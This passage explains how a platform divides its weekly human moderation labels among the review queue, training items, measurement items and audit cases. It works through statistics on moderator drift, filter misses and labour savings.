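|---|---|---|
| Human queue | 700 | 140 |
| Known items with feedback | 100 | 50 |
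| Known items without feedback | 50 | 10 |
| Audit cases | 150 | 7 or 8 |

Moderators use all 700 queue labels to make one decision on each post that the filter did not settle. That leaves no labels for second opinions, so a moderator's mistake stands unless a user appeals.

The 100 known items with feedback are for teaching. They should include plainly harmless posts, which the filter keeps out of the queue, along with clear violations and examples of each rare offence. With 20 kinds of offence and 50 violations a week, each kind would come up two or three times a week across the whole team. These items will not shift the moderators' thresholds much. Half of them are violations, but the audit cases are mostly harmless, so violations make up about 21% of what the moderators see, compared with 20% in the queue alone.

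The 50 known items without feedback are for measurement. Epping and colleagues advise keeping them separate from the teaching items and matching their prevalence to the real work, so one in five is a violation. Each moderator labels 130 of them in a 13-week quarter. For someone who flags 80% of violations and 15% of acceptable posts, the margin of error on a change in the criterion between two quarters is about 0.44. A drift of 0.4, as in the earlier example of a stricter rater, could therefore go unnoticed in one moderator. For the team, the margin is about 0.2, so the platform would notice if everyone drifted by 0.4 together.

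The 150 audit cases come from the whole stream. On average, 120 are posts that the filter cleared and 30 are from the queue, which a second moderator labels independently. One week's audit is too small to judge the filter precisely. Even if it found no violations among the 120 cleared posts, as many as 69 could remain among the 2,800 cleared that week. Over three months, the moderators would check 1,560 cleared posts and find about 20 violations. That would suggest the filter wrongly cleared about 470 posts in that time, with a plausible range from 290 to 720. The audit also gives each moderator about 24 ordinary posts a week to practise on. The platform should mix them into the queue without a marker, or moderators will learn that audit cases are nearly always acceptable and start to skim them.

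Without a filter, the moderators would have to label all 3,500 posts. Labelling only the queue would save 80% of that work, and the other 300 labels reduce the saving to 71%. A manager looking for cuts might start with the audit, because it turns up so few violations. Without the audit, the platform would have to rely on users' reports to find the 35 violations that the filter lets through each week.
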